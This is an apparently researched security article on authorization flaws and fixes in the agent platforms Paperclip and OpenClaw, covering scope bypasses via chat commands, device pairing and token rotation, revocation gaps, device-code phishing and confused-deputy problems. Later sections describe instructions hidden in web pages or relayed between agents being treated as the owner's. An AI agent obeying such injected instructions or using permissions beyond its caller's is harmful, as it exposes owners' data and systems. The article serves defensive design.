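Closing registration would have stopped strangers, but not an employee with an ordinary account. Email verification would have been a weaker obstacle, because an intruder can verify their own email address. Only the administrator check on imports would have stopped everyone who wasn't meant to create companies.

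A separate permission for agents that run commands on the server would also have broken the chain, either when the caller imported the agent or when they woke it. It would protect against more than this flaw, because someone allowed to manage a company's agents doesn't necessarily need the powers of the server's operating-system account. Paperclip later limited the adapters in certain imports, which provides some of this protection.

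Layani argued that the underlying problem was how easily a stranger could obtain board access, and that the import route just happened to be the available way in. According to the advisory, even with the import route closed, a stranger with board access could still approve or reject requests in other people's companies and cancel the runs of those companies' agents, because the routes for these actions checked for board access but not for access to the company concerned.

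According to its changelog entry *v2026.414.0*, Paperclip dealt with this by adding authorization checks to the import, approval, activity and heartbeat routes (a heartbeat is one run of an agent). The developers also added regression tests, which detect a repaired flaw if it returns. GitLab lists the same fixed version for the import flaw and for another missing authorization check in Paperclip, GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp.

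The project was right to repair the routes first, since closed registration would have left them exposed to every legitimate user. But Layani's proposal would limit the harm from the next forgotten check, because an intruder who can reach the server could no longer simply register an account to exploit it.

Paperclip now has less reason to leave registration open, because administrators add colleagues by sending an invitation link and then approving their request to join, according to its *Enable multi-user login*. The server could require a valid invitation before it creates an account, except for the first owner, who already receives a one-time link from the server's log. An owner can close registration today by setting `PAPERCLIP_AUTH_DISABLE_SIGN_UP` to `true`. Layani asked the project to document this setting, but in September 2026 it was still missing from the deployment and authentication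 tables in Paperclip's *Environment Variables*.

Published sources give different version numbers for the import fix. The advisory's version field gives 2026.410.0, and the changelog entry is for 2026.414.0. The CVE description and Oasis Security give 2026.416.0, which came out on 16 April according to NewReleases' *paperclipai/paperclip v2026.416.0* (2026). Owners should treat any version older than 2026.416.0 as vulnerable. On 17 August, the European network of national incident-response teams listed the flaw as exploited. GCVE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026), the entry for the CVE number, reproduces that listing with a confidence of 75% and no details of the attacks.

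### Configuration changes sent as chat messages

The Paperclip flaw involved two API routes. In OpenClaw, the route with the weaker permission check was text inside a message. A program connected to the gateway needs the `operator.write` scope to message an agent through `chat.send`. If the message begins with a command such as `/config`, ordinary code handles it instead of passing it to the language model. Some of these commands change settings that a direct request could change only with `operator.admin`.

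OSV traces one such request through the code for `/allowlist`, the command that changes who may write to an agent. When `chat.send` received the message, it marked the sender as authorized to use commands and attached the sender's scopes. The `/allowlist` code checked the mark but not the scopes, then edited and saved the configuration. When the same caller asked the gateway directly to change the configuration, the gateway refused with an error naming the missing administrator scope.

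The request therefore still contained the information needed for the right decision when it reached the code that saved the change. The mark showed only whether the sender could use chat commands at all. A reviewer who saw the word "authorized" in the code might reasonably have assumed that somebody had already checked the specific change.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the commands one after another:

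| What a caller with only the write scope could change | Advisory | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration, through `/config` | GHSA-hfpr-jhpq-x4rm | 2026.3.7 |
| Sessions with outside coding agents, through `/acp` | GHSA-3w6x-gv34-mqpf | 2026.3.22 |
| Lists of approved senders, through `/allowlist` | GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9 and GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83 | 2026.3.24 |
| Voice settings, through `chat.send` | GHSA-3q42-xmxv-9vfr | 2026.3.28 |
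| The level of detail in a conversation, through `/verbose` | GHSA-5h2w-qmfp-ggp6 | 2026.3.28 |
| Telegram settings and scheduled jobs, through `send` | GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7 | 2026.3.28 |

The fix for `/config` was well judged. According to the advisory of 9 March, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26501 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), changing the configuration through `chat.send` now requires the administrator scope. Callers with the write scope can still use `/config` to read settings, and the command works as before for people messaging from Telegram and other chat channels. The fixed version came out a day before the advisory.

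The researcher who reported `/config` also reported `/acp`. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's mutating internal ACP chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* (2026), published on 26 March, the developers added the administrator check to the `/acp` actions that change something. They also added tests that the check refuses a caller without the `operator.admin` scope and allows an administrator. The second test catches a check that refuses everyone, which would pass the first.

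By 23 March, the chat commands for configuration, plugins, MCP servers and outside coding agents had the administrator check, but `/allowlist` still lacked it. GitLab lists 2026.1.20 as the earliest affected version, so the flaw had existed for about two months and remained after `/config` was repaired. The two advisories of 30 March describe the same missing check. GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83 adds that `/allowlist` could save a name in both the configuration file and the separate store of paired senders, and that both needed protection. It also advises the developers to look for the same omission in other chat commands.

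Version 2026.3.28 fixed similar gaps in the voice settings and `/verbose`. Vulners' *OpenClaw Gateway operator.write can reach admin-only session reset via chat.send /reset* describes another case. Only an administrator could reset a conversation directly, but a caller with the write scope could do it by sending `/reset`, which archived the existing transcript and started a new session.

OSV's *Gateway operator.write Can Reach Admin-Class Telegram Config and Cron Persistence via send* is the most informative of these later advisories because it concerns a different method, `send`, which stricter handling of commands in `chat.send` wouldn't have covered. The routes had little in common where requests came in, but each ended in code that saved something only an administrator should change.

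### A delivery setting that bypassed the repairs

In May, OpenClaw fixed one flaw that affected several of the repaired commands. A gateway conversation can have an external delivery route, which sends the agent's replies to a service such as Telegram. A new request in that conversation may inherit the route. According to GitLab, OpenClaw could then treat a command from `chat.send` as if it had come from the external service, even though the request still had the gateway client's lower scopes.

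The earlier repairs depended on where a message came from. The function that GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83 recommends for the check, whose name ends in "ForInternalChannel", was meant for requests from gateway clients. People who write from Telegram have no gateway scopes, so OpenClaw has to authorize them in another way. When OpenClaw classified a gateway client's request as external, the scope check no longer applied.

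Corgea lists plugin, configuration, MCP, allowlist, ACP and approval-handling commands among those affected. The first stable version with the fix was 2026.5.18, and the advisory, GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff, followed on 2 July. Owners who couldn't upgrade were advised not to give the write scope to clients that could send commands into such conversations, unless they would trust those clients with administrator powers.

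If a request carries a caller's scopes, the platform should apply them wherever the reply is sent, because the reply's destination is not evidence of who made the request.

### One decision just before the operation takes effect

A platform can avoid this series of repairs by putting the authorization check in the code that performs the operation. Every route then has to call that code. In outline:

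```
authorize(caller, operation, target, interface):
    refuse if there is no rule for operation
    refuse unless the rule lets caller do this to target
    refuse if interface has a limit that excludes operation

change_configuration(caller, change, interface):
    authorize(caller, "change configuration", change, interface)
    save(change)

create_company(caller, company, interface):
    authorize(caller, "create company", company, interface)
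    save(company)
```

Here "refuse" stops the whole request. The web console, the API and the chat command all call `change_configuration`, which includes the administrator check, and no other code can save a configuration change. A developer who adds another chat command therefore doesn't have to remember the check.

The caller in this outline is whoever made the original request, with the scopes or permission level that the interface established. It must not be the server itself, because if an import function called `create_company` under the server's own identity, the check would pass for everyone. People who write from chat channels also need a permission level in the same system, so the adapter might give the owner's Telegram account the administrator level and other approved senders a lower one. OpenClaw could then apply one rule to both kinds of caller without checking whether a message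 was internal or external.

An import performs several operations, and each needs its own permission. The server should list everything the file would change, such as creating a company, adding three agents and letting one of them run commands on the server. It should authorize every item before saving any, because a refusal partway through could otherwise leave a partly created company. This design would have stopped Paperclip's import at the first item, because creating a company required an instance administrator.

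The platform also has to check permission close to the time an operation takes effect. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* teaches that an approval covers one exact effect on one exact state, and that the program should check the conditions again when it acts. For example, a person may have permission to create a scheduled job on Monday and lose that permission on Wednesday, so the platform should check again before the job runs on Friday.

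Several of OpenClaw's fixes put the check in the command's own code, before the change is made. That is much better than relying on the scope required for `chat.send`, which can't reflect what every message might do. However, each command still needed its own check, and the developers had to find the unprotected commands one by one. GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9 proposed the same kind of fix for `/allowlist`. That was the quickest way to close a known gap, but a check in the function that saves the configuration would also have protected commands nobody had reported yet.

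Paperclip's fix partly centralized its permission checks. Oasis Security describes a shared check that covers both imports and import previews. Both routes now require an instance administrator for a new company, and access to the company for an existing one. If direct creation still uses a separate check, a developer could add another way to create companies and forget to apply either check.

### What central authorization costs

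Most of the effort goes into changing existing code. Developers have to find every place that saves a setting or starts an agent, move that code into a shared function and prevent other code from bypassing it. On a platform the size of OpenClaw this could take weeks, and known flaws still need immediate repairs in the meantime. It makes sense to start with the operations that can do the most damage, such as changing the configuration or choosing a program to run.

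Some code saves settings when no caller is present, such as an upgrade routine that converts an old configuration file at start-up. This code needs its own identity with only the permissions for that job. A general exemption for internal code would be easier to write, but an outside request might later reach the exempt function, as happened with the internal calls that used OpenClaw's broad default scopes.

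Checking permission only just before the operation can also waste work. Paperclip accepts company imports of up to 1 GB by default, and a server that authorized the caller only after reading the whole file would let people without permission occupy it with large uploads. A second, simpler check at the start of the route prevents this by refusing callers who could never complete the import, leaving the detailed decision for later. If a developer forgets the early check, the server does some unnecessary work, but the later check still blocks unauthorized changes.

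Rules for whole operations can be too coarse. "Change configuration" might include both the level of detail in one conversation and the list of people who may control the agent. If both require an administrator, ordinary users can't change a harmless preference, and the owner may respond by making too many people administrators. The outline therefore passes the target to the check as well as the name of the operation. This makes the rules longer, and someone has to decide how sensitive each setting is.

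The hardest part is recognising that two routes perform the same operation. A central table wouldn't have helped Paperclip if its developers had entered "create company" with the administrator level and "import company" with board access, because the server would have enforced both rules as written. Developers need to define operations by their effects, so that an import requires whatever permissions its contents require instead of having its own level. A table does make it easier for a reviewer to compare the two rules than if they were separate conditions in a long source file.

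These drawbacks are worth accepting for a platform that several people use with different permissions. A personal assistant whose only caller is its owner has no lesser permissions to enforce, and good authentication matters more. The owner can also turn off configuration commands in chat, which removes that route. OpenClaw has settings that limit configuration changes, though GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9 describes them as a secondary control that doesn't replace the scope check.

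### Limits that belong to one interface

Interfaces can offer different operations even when authorization is central. An owner may want to change the configuration from the web console but never from a chat application, because otherwise a stolen phone with Telegram open would be enough to take over the gateway. The last line of `authorize` in the outline allows for this, and it can only further restrict what the general rule permits.

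OpenClaw's developers intended its HTTP route for running a single tool to allow only a restricted set of tools, even when the caller had valid gateway credentials. But GitLab reports in GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh that the route did not block session-control tools by default, so a caller could start a new agent session or send instructions to an existing one. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.14, and the advisory appeared on 2 March.

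The flaw mattered most on exposed or badly configured gateways, where the restricted route was supposed to reduce the damage an intruder could do. The route's limits failed because they applied to the tools a caller named in the request but not to what those tools could start.

A limit on one interface should also cover indirect ways of reaching an operation. The platform can attach the limit to the request and pass it on to any session the request starts. If that is too complicated, the interface should exclude tools that start or direct agents. A list of permitted tools would also keep any new session-control tool unavailable until someone had reviewed it.

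Some checks, such as authentication and limits on login attempts or upload size, have to stay with the interface because they depend on how the request arrived.

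## Issuing, widening and revoking credentials

An authorization check compares the requested operation with the caller's scopes. Callers who can add scopes to their own credential can pass this check even if developers have applied it correctly on every route. Between February and May 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed several flaws that let callers add scopes this way, and others that let a device keep its access after the owner revoked it.

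### From key pair to device token

OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* describes how a device obtains and uses its credential. When a new laptop connects to a gateway on another machine, the steps are roughly these:

1. The laptop creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it gives to the gateway. Its device ID is a fingerprint of the public key.
2. The gateway sends a challenge containing a random value. The laptop signs this value with its private key, along with its ID, its role and the scopes it wants. It usually sends the gateway's shared token or password too.
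3. The gateway checks the signature. It has no record of this device, so it creates a pending pairing request.
4. Somebody with enough permission approves the request.
5. The gateway issues a device token for the approved role and scopes, and the laptop stores the token.

The random value prevents an eavesdropper from reusing an old signature, but a valid signature proves only that the laptop holds the private key. Anyone can create a key pair and ask for administrator access in a signed message, so the gateway has to treat the scopes in that message as a request.

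OpenClaw can skip the approval for a direct loopback connection, but it treats a connection from the same computer through a local or private network address as remote and still requires approval. Phones can pair with a setup code, which gives them a node token and a limited operator token that can't change pairings or act as an administrator.

When the laptop reconnects, it signs a new challenge and presents its stored token. It may ask for fewer scopes on one connection without losing the rest. If it asks for more, OpenClaw opens a new pending request instead of silently widening the laptop's access. OpenClaw returns a different error from the one for an invalid token, so the client can ask the user to arrange an approval.

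If a client's shared token fails, the client may retry once with its stored device token. It retries automatically only over loopback or an encrypted connection to a server whose certificate it already expects, so that it doesn't send the token to an impostor.

### The rule for approval

Let R be the scopes a device requests, H the scopes the approver holds and G the scopes the gateway grants. The rule is:

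G ⊆ R ∩ H

Every granted scope must be one that the device requested and that the approver holds. An approver who holds a scope also holds any scopes it implies.

Suppose Dana signs in through a trusted proxy with the pairing, read and write scopes, and a new monitoring device requests read. Then R = {read} and H = {pairing, read, write}, so R ∩ H = {read}. Dana can approve the request, and the device receives read but not write, which it didn't request.

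A second device requests read and admin, but Dana holds read and not admin. OpenClaw requires the approver to hold every requested scope, so it must refuse Dana's approval and leave the request for an administrator. Otherwise Dana could create a device, have it request admin, approve the request and then use the device for admin actions that Dana's own account can't perform.

The formula needs care when a request lists no scopes. A device pairing as a node may request no operator scopes, which leaves R empty, so anyone would satisfy the rule. OpenClaw therefore allows only administrators to approve node roles in device pairing. A request to repair an existing pairing may also list no scopes and inherit the old ones, so the gateway has to apply the rule to the scopes the repaired token would carry.

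In OpenClaw, a non-administrator who connects with a device token can approve, rotate or revoke only their own device's entry. Dana could approve other devices in the example because Dana had signed in through the proxy.

### Four flaws in assigning scopes

In each of these flaws, the gateway accepted something a caller had chosen without comparing it with the right record of its own.

| Flaw | What the gateway accepted | What it should derive for itself | First fixed version |
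|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-553v-f69r-656j | A new device's statement of its own scopes | The scopes in an approved pairing | 2026.2.25 |
| CVE-2026-32922 | A caller's choice of scopes for another device's token | The limits set by the caller's current scopes and the device's approval | 2026.3.11 |
| CVE-2026-22172 | A program's statement of its scopes, with no device attached | An empty set of scopes, unless the program uses a specifically trusted path | 2026.3.12 |
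| GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr | The web console's statement of its scopes | The scopes allowed by an approved pairing or by the rules for the proxy's users | 2026.5.18 |

The first flaw affected releases 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), someone who knew the gateway's shared token or password could attach a newly created device identity and give it administrator rights before anyone had approved it. The fix requires pairing for these connections, apart from some existing exceptions for the web console.

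That fix covered clients that sent a device identity. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) describes how some clients without one could connect with the shared secret and declare any scopes, which the gateway kept without tying them to an approved device. Mondoo's *GHSA-rqpp-rjj8-7wv8* explains that the gateway now clears such scopes and that the developers added regression tests for connections without a device. An internal helper that connects over loopback keeps its scopes for local tasks.

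These two cases are flaws because they weaken pairing, which gives the owner a list of devices that use the WebSocket interface and a way to remove one without changing everybody's password. A client that invents its own scopes makes that list much less useful. Pairing does not stop a thief with the shared secret from using several HTTP routes, where OpenClaw treats anyone with the secret as a fully trusted operator.

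CVE-2026-32922 was a flaw in rotation, the replacement of a device's token with a new one. The rule here is similar to the one for approval, with A standing for the scopes already approved for the device:

G ⊆ A ∩ H

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27151* (2026) reports that when OpenClaw rotated a device's token, it checked the new token's scopes against those approved for the device but not against those the caller held. A caller with only the pairing scope could therefore rotate the token of a device approved as an administrator and obtain a new one with administrator rights. If the gateway had nodes that could run commands, the caller could then change those nodes' approval settings and run code on them. NVD's *CVE-2026-32922* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.4.

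OpenClaw's gateway now returns a replacement token only to a device that has authenticated with the old one, so even an administrator who rotates another device's token doesn't receive the new one.

The vulnerability GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr affected owners who put the web console behind a trusted proxy. The proxy identified each person, but the gateway accepted the scopes their browser requested before checking them against an approved pairing or the rules for that proxy's users. According to Corgea, a restricted user could connect with an unpaired device, request administrator rights and keep them until the connection closed or the gateway checked again.

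OSV's *CVE-2026-53821* (2026) dates the public record of this flaw to 12 June, and GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026) dates the advisory to 2 July. Both came after the fixed version was released. Owners who couldn't upgrade at once were advised to restrict the console to people who should have those scopes, and to restart the gateway after changing the proxy's authorization rules.

It was at least the third such mistake behind a trusted proxy. OSV's *GHSA-vvgp-4c28-m3jm* (2026) describes a node that could skip pairing by identifying itself as the web console. GitLab's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026) describes console sessions that sent no device identity but kept the scopes they had declared. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.22. Two months later, the developers fixed console sessions that sent a device identity nobody had approved.

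### Approval rules that some routes missed

OpenClaw checked device approvals in central code, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), the chat command for approving a device called that code without passing on the approver's scopes. OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) confirms that a caller with pairing rights alone could therefore approve a request for administrator access. The separate procedure for approving nodes didn't consistently check that the approver held every scope the node requested, according to GCVE's *GHSA-2X4X-CC5G-QMMG* (2026). Version 2026.3.28 fixed both flaws.

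The central check evidently let an approval through when the approver's scopes were missing. A safer function would require the approver's scopes as an input and, if they were still missing at run time, refuse every request for operator scopes.

In March, the developers had added the missing comparison with the caller's scopes to token rotation, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026), an advisory from April, reports that rotation could still produce a token for a role that nobody had approved for the device. A device approved as an operator shouldn't become a node because someone replaces its token. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, rotation can't produce a token for a role outside the device's pairing record.

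### How a command line logs in through a browser

OpenClaw pairs devices with its own procedure. Many other command-line programs use a standard one, which Denniss, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant*, also known as RFC 8628, designed for televisions, printers and other devices on which typing a password is awkward. It works like this:

1. The command-line client asks the server to begin a login. It receives a long device code, which it keeps to itself, and a short user code.
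2. The client shows the user the short code and a web address.
3. The user opens the address in a browser, signs in, enters the code, and approves or declines the request.
4. Meanwhile, the client sends the device code to the server every few seconds to find out whether the user has decided.
5. After an approval, the server sends the client an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens later.

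The client never handles the user's password, and the server can require multi-factor authentication in the browser as usual.

The user code has to be short enough to type. Denniss and colleagues give the example of eight letters chosen from 20 consonants, which allows 20^8, or 25.6 billion, codes. If the server permits five guesses, an attacker has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of finding a particular code. A correct guess lets the attacker approve the login with their own account, which connects the victim's client to the attacker's account but doesn't open the victim's. On an agent platform, the victim might then send private files to the attacker's account.

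### Approving a login that someone else began

Tricking a victim into approving a login is much easier for an attacker than guessing a code. The attacker starts a login on their own computer and sends the user code to the victim with a plausible reason to enter it. The victim visits the genuine sign-in page, passes multi-factor authentication and approves the request, and the server gives the token to the attacker's client.

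Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes such attacks on governments, charities and companies, which had apparently been going on since August 2024. Microsoft found no flaw in its own code that enabled them. By September 2026, criminals could buy the technique as a service. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes one of the largest of these services, which Microsoft and its partners had just disrupted.

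ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) relays findings by the security company Huntress about a single operation in November that registered 468 devices under 326 Microsoft 365 accounts at 305 organisations. Deleting the device removed the attacker's access, but resetting the victim's password didn't, because the device's credential came from the stolen token.

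A short lifetime for device codes mainly stops attacks in which the code sits unread in an inbox until it expires. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* reports that attackers got around the usual 15-minute limit by generating codes on demand.

The best defence is often to use a different login method. Kasselman, Fett and Skokan (2026), in *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, advise against the device grant when the client and the browser are on the same computer. A command-line tool on a laptop can open the browser itself and receive the result at a loopback address. An attacker who starts such a login on another computer can't collect the result as easily, because the victim's browser delivers it to the victim's own computer.

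A command line on a remote server may have no browser, so the device grant is still useful there. The approval page can show which machine made the request, where it is and which scopes it requested, and have the person confirm that they started the login. Kasselman and colleagues recommend making it at least as easy to decline as to approve. They don't expect warnings or training to be enough, since a well-made attack can look just like a normal login. A platform can also reduce the harm from a mistaken approval by withholding administrator scopes from these logins and issuing short-lived tokens for them.

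Paperclip's command-line login accepted pending requests from anyone, because requiring people to sign in before they begin a login doesn't suit a client that is logging in for the first time. Such a requirement would, however, stop strangers from obtaining codes.

OpenClaw's approval formula doesn't solve this problem either. If an administrator approves a stranger's request for administrator access, every granted scope lies within both R and H. The formula limits which scopes a person can grant but doesn't check that they go to the right device. Before approving a request, the owner should compare the device ID in it with the ID on the device they are setting up.

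### Expiry

Expiry ends access that nobody has thought to revoke, such as access through a token on a lost laptop. If an access token lasts an hour and the server checks only its signature and expiry time, a thief can use it for up to an hour, even if the owner notices the theft at once. A thief who also has the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens, so the server has to be able to revoke the refresh token. Refresh tokens can expire too, though people then have to approve their clients more often.

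Tying a token to a device's key also limits theft. OpenClaw requires every connecting device to sign the gateway's challenge, so a copied device token should be of little use without the private key, although malware on the laptop may be able to copy both. The key offers no protection if someone approves an attacker's device by mistake, because that device then holds the key needed to sign.

### Revocation and open connections

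If a gateway checks a token only when a client connects, revoking the token doesn't end connections that are already open. GCVE's *GHSA-2PR2-HCV6-7GWV* (2026) describes this flaw in OpenClaw (CVE-2026-34503). When an owner removed a device or revoked its token, the gateway updated its stored records but left the device's WebSocket connections open, so the device could keep using them until it had to reconnect. Since version 2026.3.28, the gateway has also closed the connections.

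Version 2026.3.28 still left connections open after a token was rotated. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32318* (2026) quotes the developers, who call this "a real but post-compromise revocation gap" and rate it low. An attacker needs a stolen token to benefit, so the rating is understandable. But suspected theft is one of the main reasons to rotate a token, and the thief could stay connected while the owner believed the problem was over. The developers fixed the gap in version 2026.3.31.

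A device can also hold several credentials, because OpenClaw issues a separate token for each role. Corgea explains that in CVE-2026-53843, if an owner revoked a device's node token while the device had another session open with the pairing scope, that session could restore the node's access without a new approval. Version 2026.5.26 fixed the flaw. An owner who revoked a node token on an older version should restart the gateway, then remove the device and pair it again.

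Older records caused a different failure. NHI Mgmt Group's *OpenClaw device pairing flaw exposes persistent role revocation gaps*, which draws on research by the security company Unosecur, describes devices that had paired before OpenClaw began to track tokens. Their roles were stored in the device record. When an owner revoked such a device, OpenClaw reported success, but there was no token to cancel. At the next check, the code found no token and fell back on the stored roles, so the device kept its access. After the fix, a record without a token gives the device no roles. Owners can find affected devices by looking for records with roles but no token, and should pair them again.

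To avoid these failures, a gateway can revoke a device in this order:

1. Remove the device's approved roles and scopes.
2. Cancel its tokens for every role.
3. Close all its open connections.

Many clients reconnect automatically, so if the gateway closed the connections before revoking the token, a client could return with a token that still worked.

All three steps may still miss a connection that is halfway through authentication. To catch it, the gateway can keep a counter for each device and increase it at every rotation or revocation. The gateway records the counter's value for each connection when it reads the device's permissions, and refuses any later request on that connection if the counter has changed. This requires one small lookup per request. Checking only every five minutes would avoid most of those lookups, but a revoked device that the three steps missed could keep giving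 instructions to agents for up to five minutes.

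## Keeping an agent within its caller's permissions

Scopes limit what the holder of a credential can do directly. On an agent platform, a caller can also ask an agent to do something, and the agent acts with its own credentials, which may allow much more than the caller's. The platform therefore has to prevent a caller who can't change the configuration from getting an agent to change it.

### The confused deputy

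The problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in that directory.

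Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains why the compiler couldn't rely on checking file names. A check for the billing file would miss other sensitive files in SYSX, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with legitimate access to it. The code that wrote the output was correct at first but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler had both its own authority and the customer's, and no way to indicate which one it was using to open a file.

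Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their own authority and the customer's. The compiler could then open the debugging file under the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse if the customer had named the billing file. But some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and permit the holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already having one.

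### An agent with its owner's credentials

An AI agent that takes messages from people other than its owner can give them access that only the owner should have. Suppose Maya connects an agent to her company's files and lets her colleague Ben message it on Slack. Ben asks for the salary spreadsheet, which Maya is allowed to open but he isn't. The agent sends the file server a request with Maya's credential and no information about Ben, so the server allows it.

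Tymshare's customer needed to know the billing file's name. Ben's task is easier because the agent can search for the spreadsheet. He might even get confidential data by accident if he asks a broad question.

An agent that uses only its own credential also needs too much access. Alan Karp points out on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C that such a service needs permission to read any file that any of its users might name.

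OpenClaw's developers accept this arrangement on a gateway whose users trust each other. It becomes a flaw when the platform has limits for some callers, such as tokens with only the write scope, and an agent lets those callers exceed them.

### Requiring permission from both sides

The remedy is to allow an action only if both the caller and the agent have permission for it. If C is the set of the caller's permissions and A is the agent's, the agent may use P on the caller's behalf:

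P = C ∩ A

In this example, the scopes are:

- Ben: C = {`calendar.read`, `invoices.read`, `payroll.read`}
- The agent: A = {`calendar.read`, `calendar.write`, `invoices.read`, `mail.send`}
- Both: P = {`calendar.read`, `invoices.read`}

Ben can ask the agent to check the calendar or find an invoice. It can't send email for him because he doesn't have `mail.send`. He can open payroll records himself, but the agent can't show them to him because Maya never gave it access. If this agent passes Ben's request to a second agent with permissions B, the second agent may use only the permissions that Ben and both agents share (C ∩ A ∩ B).

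Comparing the caller's permissions with the agent's has to include the resources each scope covers, as well as the scope's name. Tymshare's customer and the compiler both had permission to write files, but not the same files. If Ben's `calendar.read` covers only his own calendar and the agent's covers only Maya's, the agent shouldn't read either calendar for him.

Applied strictly, the rule would have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, since customers had no permission to write to the statistics file. Agent platforms do similar housekeeping, such as keeping an audit log. Ordinary code can do this under the platform's own identity, as long as neither the caller nor the model chooses the target.

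Owners sometimes want an agent to do things its callers can't. Maya might want clients to book meetings with her without being able to edit her calendar. She could give them permission for a new operation, "request a 30-minute meeting", whose code finds a free slot and uses her credential to add the meeting. Writing this operation takes more work than letting the agent edit the calendar for anyone who asks, but clients can't use it to delete her appointments.

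Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building customer-service agents, applies a similar rule to stored files. According to Google Cloud's *Access control*, when a request makes Dialogflow read or write files in Google's storage service on the caller's behalf, the caller needs permission for those files as well as for Dialogflow.

The intersection rule doesn't protect Maya from instructions hidden in a web page that she asks the agent to summarise, because she is the caller and the agent can use every permission they share. Giving the agent fewer permissions helps. An agent that only summarises pages, for example, doesn't need permission to send email. Default permissions may be too broad. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gained privileged access through the default permissions of an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform.

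### How OpenClaw requests gained permissions

In March and April 2026, OpenClaw fixed three flaws in which a request gained permissions its caller didn't have.

| Flaw | What the caller had | What the request could use | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32051 | The write scope | Tools reserved for the owner | 2026.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-32916 (GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728) | No gateway credential | Administrator scopes | 2026.3.11 |
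| CVE-2026-42429 | The read scope | The write scope | 2026.4.8 |

CVE-2026-32051 is the closest to Hardy's case. A caller with the write scope could start an agent that could use the owner-only `gateway` and `cron` tools, which manage the gateway and its scheduled jobs. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7. The flaw affected installations that issued tokens with limited scopes. VulnCheck's *Authorization Bypass in Agent Runs via Owner-Only Tool Access* (2026) attributes it to inconsistent checks while the agent was running.

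OpenClaw now enforces the owner-only restriction consistently during a run. The platform has to check the caller's permissions at each tool call, because the model hasn't yet chosen its tools when the run starts. If the caller isn't the owner, the platform can also leave owner-only tools off the list it gives the model. The agent is then less likely to attempt calls that will fail, but the check at each call is still necessary.

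The flaw CVE-2026-32916 gave plugins' internal requests administrator scopes. Some plugin routes skip the gateway's authentication so that the plugin can run its own checks on messages from an outside service. According to OSV, the component that managed agents for plugins sent these routes' requests under an invented operator identity, so an outsider could use the routes to read or delete conversations and start agents. The component was new, and the flaw existed only from version 2026.3.7 until the fix in 2026.3.11.

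OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): propagate real gateway client into plugin subagent runtime* describes the repair. The component now passes on the real caller's identity if there is one. On routes where the plugin does its own authentication, the component still uses an invented identity, but with the write scope instead of administrator rights. A later advisory, GHSA-mhgq-xpfq-6r66, reported that unauthenticated requests to these routes still received the write scope in version 2026.3.28. According to OSV, the developers rated the problem as medium severity because it should matter only on some plugin routes.

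An unidentified caller has no permissions, so C and P are both empty. The caller's request shouldn't be able to direct an agent until the plugin has verified it. Even then, the plugin needs only enough permission for its purpose, such as adding a message to one conversation.

CVE-2026-42429 affected plugin routes that used the gateway's authentication. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Gateway plugin HTTP auth* (2026), a plugin's code could run with the write scope even when a trusted proxy had identified the person and requested only read access. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity, though INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42429* (2026) lists much higher scores. Even if the low rating is right, the flaw matters because an owner who set up a read-only dashboard would reasonably expect it not to have write access.

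### Messages between agents

OpenClaw's agents can send messages to each other's conversations with the `sessions_send` tool. Before version 2026.2.13, the receiving conversation stored these messages under the role "user", like messages from a person. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026), software that read the conversation later couldn't distinguish the two. For example, a helper agent might pass on an instruction it had found on a web page, and the main agent might treat it as the owner's.

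The fix labels messages between agents as coming from another conversation, but keeps their role as "user" for compatibility with model providers. OpenClaw's code for reading transcripts and building the agent's memory uses the label, and the model receives a note with the same information.

Ordinary code can enforce rules based on this label. It might withhold the owner's tools from a run that another agent's message started, or stop the platform from saving that message as one of the owner's preferences. The note to the model is much weaker protection, because the model can read the note and still follow the instruction in the message.

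A label that says only that a message came from "another conversation" doesn't show whose request began the exchange. If Ben's agent messages a second agent, the platform needs Ben's permissions to work out what the second agent may do for him. The label also doesn't limit which conversations an agent can write to. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) describes shared agents whose tools could reach more conversations than some owners intended.

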